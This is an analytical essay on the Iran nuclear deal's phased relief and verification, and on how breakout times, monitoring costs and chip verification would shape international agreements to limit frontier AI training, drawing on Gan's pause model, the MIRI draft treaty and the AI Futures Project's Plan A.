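The memorandum matched the quick military steps but left Iran's most valuable benefit until the end. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Turan's *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported one American official saying that Iran would get its frozen money in phases tied to "verifiable milestones", and another saying that none had yet been released. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, according to Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). By mid-November, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported, Trump was suggesting that he did not need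 a deal.

The two sides had agreed that Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched material on site under IAEA supervision. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had mentioned two alternatives, exporting the material or keeping it in Iran under monitoring (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA chief says US-Iran talks close to nuclear framework agreement*). The three options differ greatly in how easily Iran could reverse them. Monitored storage would leave about 60 separative work units (SWU) to complete for the next bomb, compared with about 1,700 after dilution to reactor grade and 5,000 if all enriched uranium were exported. Grossi said inspectors would first have to check how much material there was.

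In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still could not verify the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, and so could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The agency had planned to inspect an enrichment plant near Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, on the day the bombing began. It does not know the plant's exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

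This does not mean that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no repair work at the damaged sites since June 2025, and American and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has not resumed. In May, Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported a US estimate that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) puts the equivalent estimate from before the 2025 strikes at three to six months. These estimates cover the whole weapon, so they cannot be compared with the breakout times in the table. They also rest on intelligence about a stockpile that nobody has inspected for over a year.

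Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Four days later the United States and its European allies accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran argues that its enemies could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. The IRA had a similar worry about inspections of its arms dumps, but the danger is greater for Iran because it has already been bombed twice.

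### Was the schedule at fault?

Supporters of the deal can argue that its phasing worked as intended until an election in Washington broke the arrangement, and the record from 2016 to 2018 supports them. Iran finished its physical steps in three months, the relief arrived on the day inspectors confirmed them, and Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years, including a year after the United States had left. But the negotiators knew that the relief might not outlast one president, because American presidential elections come every four years and the deal's opponents had said openly that they would abandon it.

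Critics of the deal fault its expiry dates. Institute for Science and International Security (2016) found from Iran's long-term enrichment plan that Iran would add more powerful centrifuges in years 11 to 13, after which it apparently faced no restriction on building and deploying two of the advanced types. If Iran had tripled its output to 15,000 SWU a year while staying within the 300 kg stockpile limit, breakout would have fallen to a little over three months, a serious weakness in a deal meant to give a year's warning. But the capacity limits would not have begun to lapse until January 2026, and the stockpile limits would have held until 2031. Without the deal, breakout was under a week by May 2025. The expiry dates may explain why Trump wanted a different agreement, but they are not a reason to think that leaving this one would have made the United States safer.

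Responsibility for what followed is also disputed. In February 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the American withdrawal "dealt a profound blow to trust". The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, replies that Iran built up highly enriched uranium far beyond any plausible civilian need instead of simply waiting for diplomacy. It adds that Iran's basic inspection duties come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the American withdrawal did not affect. Both points are fair. The withdrawal explains why Iran stopped observing the 2015 limits, but it did not oblige Iran to enrich uranium to 60 percent.

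The reversibility of the sanctions relief seems to explain more of the failure than either the phasing or the expiry dates. In January 2016 Iran passed safely through the window that the schedule was designed to shorten. It was exposed again from then on, because the United States could stop keeping its side of the deal at any time and the deal imposed no penalty for doing so. Iran could respond only by rebuilding its nuclear programme. In the models of gradual disarmament, reversible steps make a party safer. But Iran's threat to reverse its steps did not restore the relief, and reversing them brought Iran close enough to a bomb to be attacked, without giving it a weapon that might have deterred the attackers.

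Iran would have been better protected if more of its reward had been in forms that couldn't be taken back, such as cash, aircraft or finished power stations, with its largest handovers of uranium spaced out to match those deliveries. This would have slowed the deal and kept Iran two months from a bomb's worth of uranium for longer. In 2015 the United States was unwilling to wait that long, and many in Congress already thought Iran was getting too much money too soon.

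## How fast a party could break out of an agreed limit on AI

The breakout calculation that negotiators used for Iran also works for a limit on AI training, with chips in place of centrifuges:

breakout time = time to regain access to the chips + training FLOP needed / (usable chips × FLOP per second of each × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

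### How long one training run takes

For example, a party with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent utilization, could perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If engineers found a method that needed only a third as much computing for the same result, the run would take about 10 days.

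| Illustrative case | Days to regain chips | Days to train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 100,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP, threefold gain in efficiency | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 145 | 145 |
| 100,000 chips, 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 289 | 289 |
| 100,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP, chips out of reach for two months | 60 | 29 | 89 |
| The same, with a threefold gain in efficiency | 60 | 10 | 70 |

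Better algorithms shorten only the training time. Once a run takes 10 days, nearly all the remaining delay comes from getting the chips back, and an agreement can control how long that takes.

The figures in the example are small by current standards. The first model above 10^26 FLOP recorded by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and the trend pointed to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. The party in the example therefore has about half a percent of that total.

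Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* makes a similar calculation for an imagined American national project. It has 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days and performing about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At the speed and utilization in the example, the same chips would perform about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, less than a third as much. Inspectors could therefore count every chip correctly and still be wrong about breakout time by a factor of three.

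In theory, those 27 million chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in under three hours. A real project could not use them all so efficiently on one training run, and it would need engineers, data and many experiments before the final run. But a large AI power that keeps its chips ready for use could exceed a limit of this size almost as soon as it decided to, so its breakout time depends mainly on what it has done with the chips.

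### What it takes to undo each kind of cut

The times in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the party still has its staff, its power supply and its software.

| Step | Time to undo | What the rival would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run | Minutes to hours, from a saved copy of the partly trained model | Perhaps nothing |
| Leaving chips idle at home | Hours to days | Power use, if it has a way to measure it |
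| Moving chips to inspected sites at home | Days to weeks | The removal of its inspectors or their equipment |
| Placing chips where the rival can reach them | Possibly never, if the rival acts | An attempt to move or restart them |
| Destroying chips | Many months or years, depending on who makes new ones | New purchases and construction |

A step near the bottom of the table gives the rival more time to respond to cheating, but it also slows the party's own response if the rival cheats. Suppose inspectors discover a secret training programme after two months. A victim with idle chips can resume training within days, but one that destroyed its chips has to buy more and may have to build a data centre to run them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives a build time of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned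 one of gigawatt size. A victim that had to build would therefore be at least six months behind before its first new run began.

Inspected sites are a reasonable compromise for that reason. Like the containers that held the Maoists' rifles in Nepal, they let the owner recover its strength but make it very hard to do so unnoticed.

### Chips within a rival's reach

A party could make its promise more believable by giving the rival power over its chips. Finke mentions proposals under which states would hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt a rival's development by withholding a key. He hopes for such a system but plans for an agreement without one.

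Suppose two states each need a fresh code from the other every week to keep their large data centres running. If one starts a forbidden run, the other stops sending codes, and the run ends within a week instead of finishing on day 29. The cheating state would presumably stop sending codes too, but then both states' data centres would stop and neither would have gained a lead. This margin depends on algorithms, however. A tenfold gain in efficiency would shorten the run to about three days, and it would finish before the next weekly code was due.

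The arrangement also lets either state shut down the other's computing over an unrelated quarrel, which would be serious if banks and hospitals relied on the same chips. The arrangement would protect each state much better if its rival could stop its chips but not use them. If a state's data centre were on the rival's territory, the rival could seize it and add the chips to its own. If each state's data centres were within range of the other's missiles, whichever state struck first could destroy the other's chips and keep its own.

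### Knowledge that nobody can take back

Some concessions, such as disclosing a better training method, do not belong in the table because they cannot be undone. If the agreement collapses a year after the disclosure, the inventor can restart its data centres, but the rival still has the method and can break out faster with it.

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it with much less computing power than it took to train. A party could delete the copies that inspectors know about, but it could not show that it had made no others. Inspectors can count chips before and after a cut, but they have no reliable way to know how many copies of a model existed at the start.

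An agreement that requires both sides to open their research to each other places the same obligation on each, but it transfers more knowledge to the follower because the leader has more to teach. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, researchers have to publish their ideas. That makes secret research less valuable but leaves the leader with a permanent loss if the deal fails.

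### A pause with a clock

Training one model above a FLOP limit matters only if the model changes what its owner can do to its rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, therefore measures how long a country that secretly resumes research needs to catch up with a rival that has stopped. Gan models two countries, one six months behind the other.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by absorbing what the leader has learned. At the start, the leader's knowledge accounts for about 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so it slows as it gets closer and takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

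Gan next supposes that both countries agree to pause. Their capabilities stay the same, but they keep installing chips, and he assumes that computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause has the same capabilities as when the pause began but more chips, and it catches up in 8.61 months. If it starts cheating after two years, it catches up in 5.74 months.

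For the leader to restart while it is still ahead, this condition must hold:

detection time + response time < catch-up time

The leader can also restart safely if the agreed pause ends before the follower catches up. If the pause lasts longer, a fixed deadline for detection becomes inadequate as it goes on. A rule that inspectors must find any secret programme within a year would barely be adequate for one that began on the first day. If the programme began in month 12, inspectors could find it ten months later and still meet the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month earlier.

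In Powell's account of war, a visible shift in power makes a deal unsafe. Under an agreed limit on AI, the danger comes from chips that both sides are allowed to have, while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. A government that watched only the capability of its rival's models would not see that it had less and less time to respond.

### How the dates follow from the model

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. He gives each country the same values, in arbitrary units.

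| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The critical window follows in three steps:

1. A cheat escapes detection within the window with probability e^(−mw). If it escapes it gets 3.2, and if inspectors catch it, the rival restarts and it gets 1.0. Keeping to the pause is at least as good when 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.
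2. Monitoring costs each country 27m. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
3. With m at that maximum, w must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating |
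|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

Catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would no longer voluntarily renew the arrangement. This date changes greatly under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
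| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both also do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

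Matched safety research moves the date to 25.5 because it makes the pause less risky. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of keeping to the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

Month 31.8 differs from the other dates because deterrence never fails in that case. The pause lasts 36 months, so 4.2 months remain at that point, which is how long the follower would need to catch up. Cheating that began later could not succeed before the leader restarts on schedule, so the calculation no longer applies.

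Each month that the leader needs to restart shortens cooperation by about four months. A leader that wants a long pause therefore has good reason to keep its chips intact and connected, even though that does not reassure the follower.

A follower as well equipped as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, mainly because it would not depend on what it learns from the leader. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the assumed monitoring cost, the catch-up time needed for an agreement to begin drops to 3.45 months, so two such countries could begin an agreement that would otherwise be impossible.

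### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose the values in the game and the cost of monitoring without evidence. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from forecasters' judgements, not from measurements. The dates therefore depend on these assumptions, and 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a treaty would be likely to last.

He also assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks with computing power, and a year's progress at full speed gives the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

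The game also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it to disable the leader's defences. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI better than the best human experts first, in month 39.6. If only the final result matters, the follower's cheating achieves much less than the game assumes.

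Inspections in the model can also deter cheating without being likely to catch it in time. At the start, cheating becomes unattractive once inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries paid as much as they were willing to, a cheat would still have a 51 percent chance of success. Those odds may be tolerable if governments weigh them as the model assumes, but they offer poor protection against a leader who overestimates his chances.

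More chips shorten the time needed to catch up under almost any assumptions, though the specific dates are less certain. If the parties froze the number and quality of their chips along with their research, catch-up time in this model would stay constant.

### Chips that nobody has counted

All these calculations start from a known stock of chips, but a government might hide some. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Assuming the worst about the remaining 1.5 percent, the group estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who wrote this account, also wrote parts of the scenario, so he is not a neutral source.

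The breakout formula gives a much shorter time than a decade because it concerns a different threshold. If 1.5 percent of today's 20 million H100-equivalents went missing, those 300,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 10 days. That would put a secret project roughly where companies were in early 2025. The decade is for gaining a decisive advantage, which would require the project to overtake everyone using the other 98.5 percent legally and to do most of the research with far fewer chips.

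The estimate is therefore most vulnerable to a large gain in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if modest academic hardware could one day train a dangerous AI, no agreement of this kind could work, since anyone might be hiding a few machines. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader objected that limits on giant data centres would not stop researchers from discovering an algorithm that made this possible. Another warned that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of one, each could run powerful systems without the other finding out. The warning was about a proposal for each country's officials to watch the other's laboratories, but it applies to any deal that relies on counting chips. A more optimistic reader thought that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and that a small project therefore could not make much progress alone.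 Nobody in the exchange offered measurements, but their disagreement matters more than whether the figure is 1.5 percent or 3.

The scenario tries to limit algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing. This makes sense against small hidden projects, which can use a leaked idea but not someone else's data centre. If 300,000 hidden chips equal 1.5 percent of the legal stock, that share falls to 0.15 percent when the legal stock grows tenfold and rises to 15 percent when the parties cut it to a tenth.

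But in Gan's model, the same growth in legal chips that makes a hidden project unimportant also shortens the time each government has to respond if the other openly seizes its own data centres. Some readers of the AI Futures Project scenario preferred to cap computing power and accept slower progress in algorithms as a result. One of them guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. A government that trusts its search for hidden chips should prefer a cap on computing power, while one that fears it has missed many has more reason to let the legal stock grow.

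### Leaving with four months' notice

When a state leaves an agreement openly instead of cheating, the others know from the first day. Finke considers how China and the NATO states might end an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on its own, citing extraordinary events, after giving four months' notice.

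Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state that never signed, and was once far behind, buys enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free to respond by the time the non-signatory was ready. Finke is therefore concerned with a non-signatory catching up rather than a party breaking out.

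His reasoning sets a maximum length for the notice, because a longer one would tie signatories down while the outsider overtook them. The notice must also be at least as long as the remaining parties' response time, so that they can restart before the departing state can legally train above the cap. Four months is plenty for a state whose chips are idle at inspected sites. If the agreement had required the state to destroy its chips, four months would equal the fastest construction on record, with no time left to obtain new ones.

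Past treaties have required very different periods of notice before a party withdraws. The START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months and its successor, New START, required three, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. A four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because he considers the naval treaty relatively successful. The naval treaty is weak support for leaving it out, since any party could end that treaty after a minimum term without giving a reason, and Japan did so.

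Finke acknowledges a weakness in the fixed term. Companies that expect the cap to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race, so the last year of the agreement may be its most dangerous. Disarmament unravels in the same way when the parties know which stage is the last. A government that wants the agreement to end can also reject every proposed condition until the five-year term expires.

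### Where the comparison with civil war fails

Unlike most civil-war settlements, an AI agreement would have both sides make cuts. Suppose the leader has 15 million chips and the follower 5 million, and each gives up 90 percent. The leader keeps its three-to-one advantage, but hidden chips, like hidden soldiers, matter more as the totals fall. If the follower has concealed another 300,000 chips, the leader's actual advantage is 2.8 to one before the cuts and 1.9 to one afterwards.

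The leader gives up more, however. It loses 13.5 million chips while the follower loses 4.5 million, and it also loses its chance of winning the race outright. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept a deal partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The stronger side therefore has the most reason to refuse at the start, whereas in a civil war the weaker side does. How much the leader loses depends on the terms. Gan's pause preserves the gap between the two countries, while the AI Futures Project scenario would erase it by applying one rising ceiling to both. A leader asked to accept the common ceiling would probably want something in return.

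Once a pause has begun, the follower may have more reason to cheat than the leader. If both expect the leader to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and Gan's date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If they expect 60 percent, it moves to month 2.9. Favoring the leader in an agreement may make it easier for the leader to sign, but also harder for the follower to keep.

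Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, since they would have no guarantor to compel them and no keys to each other's chips. The only other penalty for cheating is that the victim may resume the race. A rebel army that stops handing in its rifles is safer, at least for a while, but a country that resumes the race makes a catastrophe more likely for itself as well as for the cheat.

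That can make the leader's threat to restart hard to believe. In the game, a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but in Gan's underlying simulation the chance is 80 percent. At that level, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so no amount of monitoring would deter one. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where the risk is 28 percent, the leader would be willing to answer a breakout by restarting from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only through month 0.1.

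## Building verification before limits on AI take effect

A government can respond to a breakout only if it detects one, and nobody has yet built most of the equipment that would reveal a forbidden AI training run. States that want to limit AI must therefore decide whether to impose the limits first or first build the means to verify compliance.

If two states start with the limit, the honest one stops training before it can verify that its rival has stopped too, and it remains vulnerable until inspections work. If they start with verification, both keep building more capable systems while inspections are being set up, and a state that expects inspections has time to hide chips. Suppose inspections take 18 months to set up and a country's stock of chips doubles every six months. When the limit takes effect, the country has eight times as many chips. If it sent one in every hundred new chips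 to a secret site, it has hidden the equivalent of 7 percent of its original stock.

Delay may also make verification harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that inspectors can tell whether chips are training a new model much more easily than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. They thought the models of 2025 could contribute little to such research. As models improve, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, and Scher and colleagues warn that this could become impossible.

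### How arms control ordered the two

In the INF Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They phased in the limit and its verification together.

| Time | Limit | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Signing, December 1987 | None yet | Both sides exchange lists of missiles, launchers and sites |
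| Entry into force, June 1988 | Production and flight tests end | Both sides update their lists within 30 days |
| Days 30 to 90 | Destruction begins | Inspectors compare the lists with what is at the sites |
| First three years | Both sides destroy all the missiles | Inspectors watch the destruction and visit sites at short notice |
| Next ten years | The ban continues | Short-notice visits and factory monitoring continue |

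Neither side was badly exposed while inspectors checked the lists, because each still had most of the missiles in question and a large arsenal of longer-range ones. But the lists depended on each side's honesty. In 1990, Western governments learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria held dozens of Soviet missiles of a banned type. Moscow had left them off its list and said it had transferred them before signing. Inspections ended in 2001, though the treaty remained in force. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile after inspections had ended, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

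The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions requires its monitoring system to be ready when the ban takes legal effect. Seismologists had spent two decades testing ways to share data before the treaty was complete. A preparatory commission then began building a network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect shock waves and radioactive particles. Most of the network now works, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The ban has still not taken effect because the United States, China and several other states that must ratify the treaty have not done so. Good monitoring removed one objection to the treaty but was not enough to persuade these governments to accept the ban.

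Chips would be harder to monitor than nuclear tests. An explosion sends waves to stations in other countries, whereas a training run produces little that a foreign sensor could identify. Inspectors therefore need access to the site or very good intelligence.

Governments can also choose to limit only what they can already check. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could begin with the largest data centres, though cheaters would then know which sites to avoid.

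### When inspections endanger the inspected side

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that when a state shows inspectors enough to rule out cheating, what they see may help an enemy attack it. Suppose a rival must locate 70 percent of a state's missiles to be confident that the state is complying, but needs to locate only 50 percent to destroy its deterrent in a surprise attack. Even if both states want the limit, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the rival would leave the inspected state vulnerable to that attack.

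Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had good reason to worry, because American intelligence used the UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and the United States and Britain bombed the country in 1998.

An AI agreement would create a similar danger because it would reveal where a country's chips are. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because chips gathered at declared sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. Their draft also permits sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, against a state that tries to build superintelligence. A state that complied would therefore give its rival a list of targets, which is what Iran now says it fears from nuclear inspections.

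Inspectors could also learn how a rival trains its models. Better technology could make more agreements possible by letting inspectors confirm compliance while learning less. The INF inspectors stationed outside missile factories, for example, could weigh departing trucks and in some cases X-ray them, but could not enter the factories.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For any run above 10^22, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and give written approval. Sixteen H100 chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The 10^24 limit is about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok-3. The limit is this low to account for better algorithms, since nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before it exists.

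Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared and monitored site. An appendix sets out a schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The table compares the schedule's deadlines with the time one cluster would need to reach the upper threshold.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
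| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would thus register all but the very largest clusters at about the time each could first break the ban, or shortly before. The very largest are the hardest to hide, and under the proposal governments would find them before the agreement starts. This is a sensible way to apply a limit before the checking is complete.

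Registering clusters in stages works less well if a cheat links several small ones. Ten clusters of 100 chips could in theory match one cluster of 1,000 and reach the threshold in 12 days, almost three months before their registration was due. The draft restricts research into training across scattered sites, but some methods for doing this already exist. The draft also acknowledges that staged registration may give states more opportunities to hide chips. Its main text is stricter than the appendix and gives states 120 days to consolidate all the clusters it covers.

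Another rule requires chips whose use nobody can yet verify to stay switched off, with inspectors or other approved methods confirming that they are off. Inspectors can check this much more easily than they can check what a running chip is computing, so the limit could take effect before verification technology improves. The chips' owners would also have a strong reason to help develop that technology, because they could then turn their chips back on. But the rule might be hard to maintain, because governments would be shutting down AI services that people and companies use every day.

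The draft is weakest where one side suspects the other of hiding something. Either side could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the agreement's executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. Each could therefore veto an inspection of itself, as each side in Angola could block a ruling on its own violations. The accuser would learn something from a refusal and could still use spies and satellites, but it would have to decide how to respond without inspecting the site.

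In another appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might reach and carry out such an agreement:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other each year about their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
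3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Once they have solved those problems, the world builds it safely.

The authors call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. Both sides would test verification in stage three, before the limits apply in stage four. But the path has no dates, and nothing in the first three stages slows AI development. If those stages took three years, models might well have reached the point where the authors expect monitoring to become much harder.

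### Plan A starts with new chips

The AI Futures Project published its Plan A scenario in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips by telling manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers and sending auditors to make sure they did. They would then trace existing chips through sales records, move them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors, and install monitoring equipment that needs another one to two years of development. From the early 2030s, they would train more capable models under a shared ceiling that would rise for both at the same time and rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reached roughly the level of the best human experts.

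Controlling new chips first makes sense because every month of untracked production adds more chips that inspectors must later find. But this may be harder than the plan's supporters suggest. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, despite American export controls. China is also building its own chip industry, so an agreement would need auditors inside Chinese factories from the start.

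Plan A's supporters do not expect the equipment to cost much. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox give an initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

The plan avoids a long freeze partly because its supporters expect political backing to fade. One estimate in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put the chance that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts by 2040 without detection at about 10 percent, and the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 percent. These are judgements based on a model, but if they are roughly right, spending several years perfecting inspections before starting could be a mistake.

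### What inspectors could check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing follows the rules, and that the state has no large amount of undeclared computing. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to catch a violation by itself. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside: sensors that measure things like power use, and taps on the cables between chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

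The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government that can frighten its researchers into silence may weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The technical layers would depend less on anyone's courage, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until there is substantial further research.

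*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also concludes that most verification methods need years of work, but that inspectors with access to data centres could often do the same job. The table combines its estimates with those of Baker and colleagues and the MIRI draft.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Now, if states grant access |
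| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Potentially any violation | Now, but with uncertain results |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips cannot easily train a large model together | Probably soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure monitoring processors added to existing chips | What the chips are running | Perhaps under two years to design and test, then time to install |
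| Repeating part of a declared training run | The declaration is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Chips with built-in security against states | Where the chips are and what they run | Two to five years, then more time to make or refit chips |

Slow connections between chips are promising because they allow useful work to continue. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that run a model to answer questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. They would need to visit the site but not to see the owner's code.

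To rule out a forbidden run at a site with fast connections, inspectors have to account for how its chips were used. A site with 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 694,000 of them, or just under 10 percent, so inspectors can rule out such a run that month if they verify more than about 90 percent of the site's computing. A stricter limit may be safer, but it is much harder to check, because ruling out an unreported run of 10^22 FLOP requires verifying about 99.9 percent. If a cheat can divide a run among ten sites or ten months, inspectors must leave an even smaller share unverified at each site or in each month.

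Finding undeclared chips is likely to be the hardest task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that most of them focus on chips already being monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training needs less computing power. Satellites reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones, while the MIRI draft is meant to find clusters of just over 16.

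Epoch AI has identified facilities containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Governments should do better because they could demand records and question staff. The AI Futures Project expects them to trace 98.5 percent, though this is still a forecast.

Companies' announcements about their data centers are not a reliable substitute for verification. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, found that the announcements sometimes differed from the activity visible at the sites.

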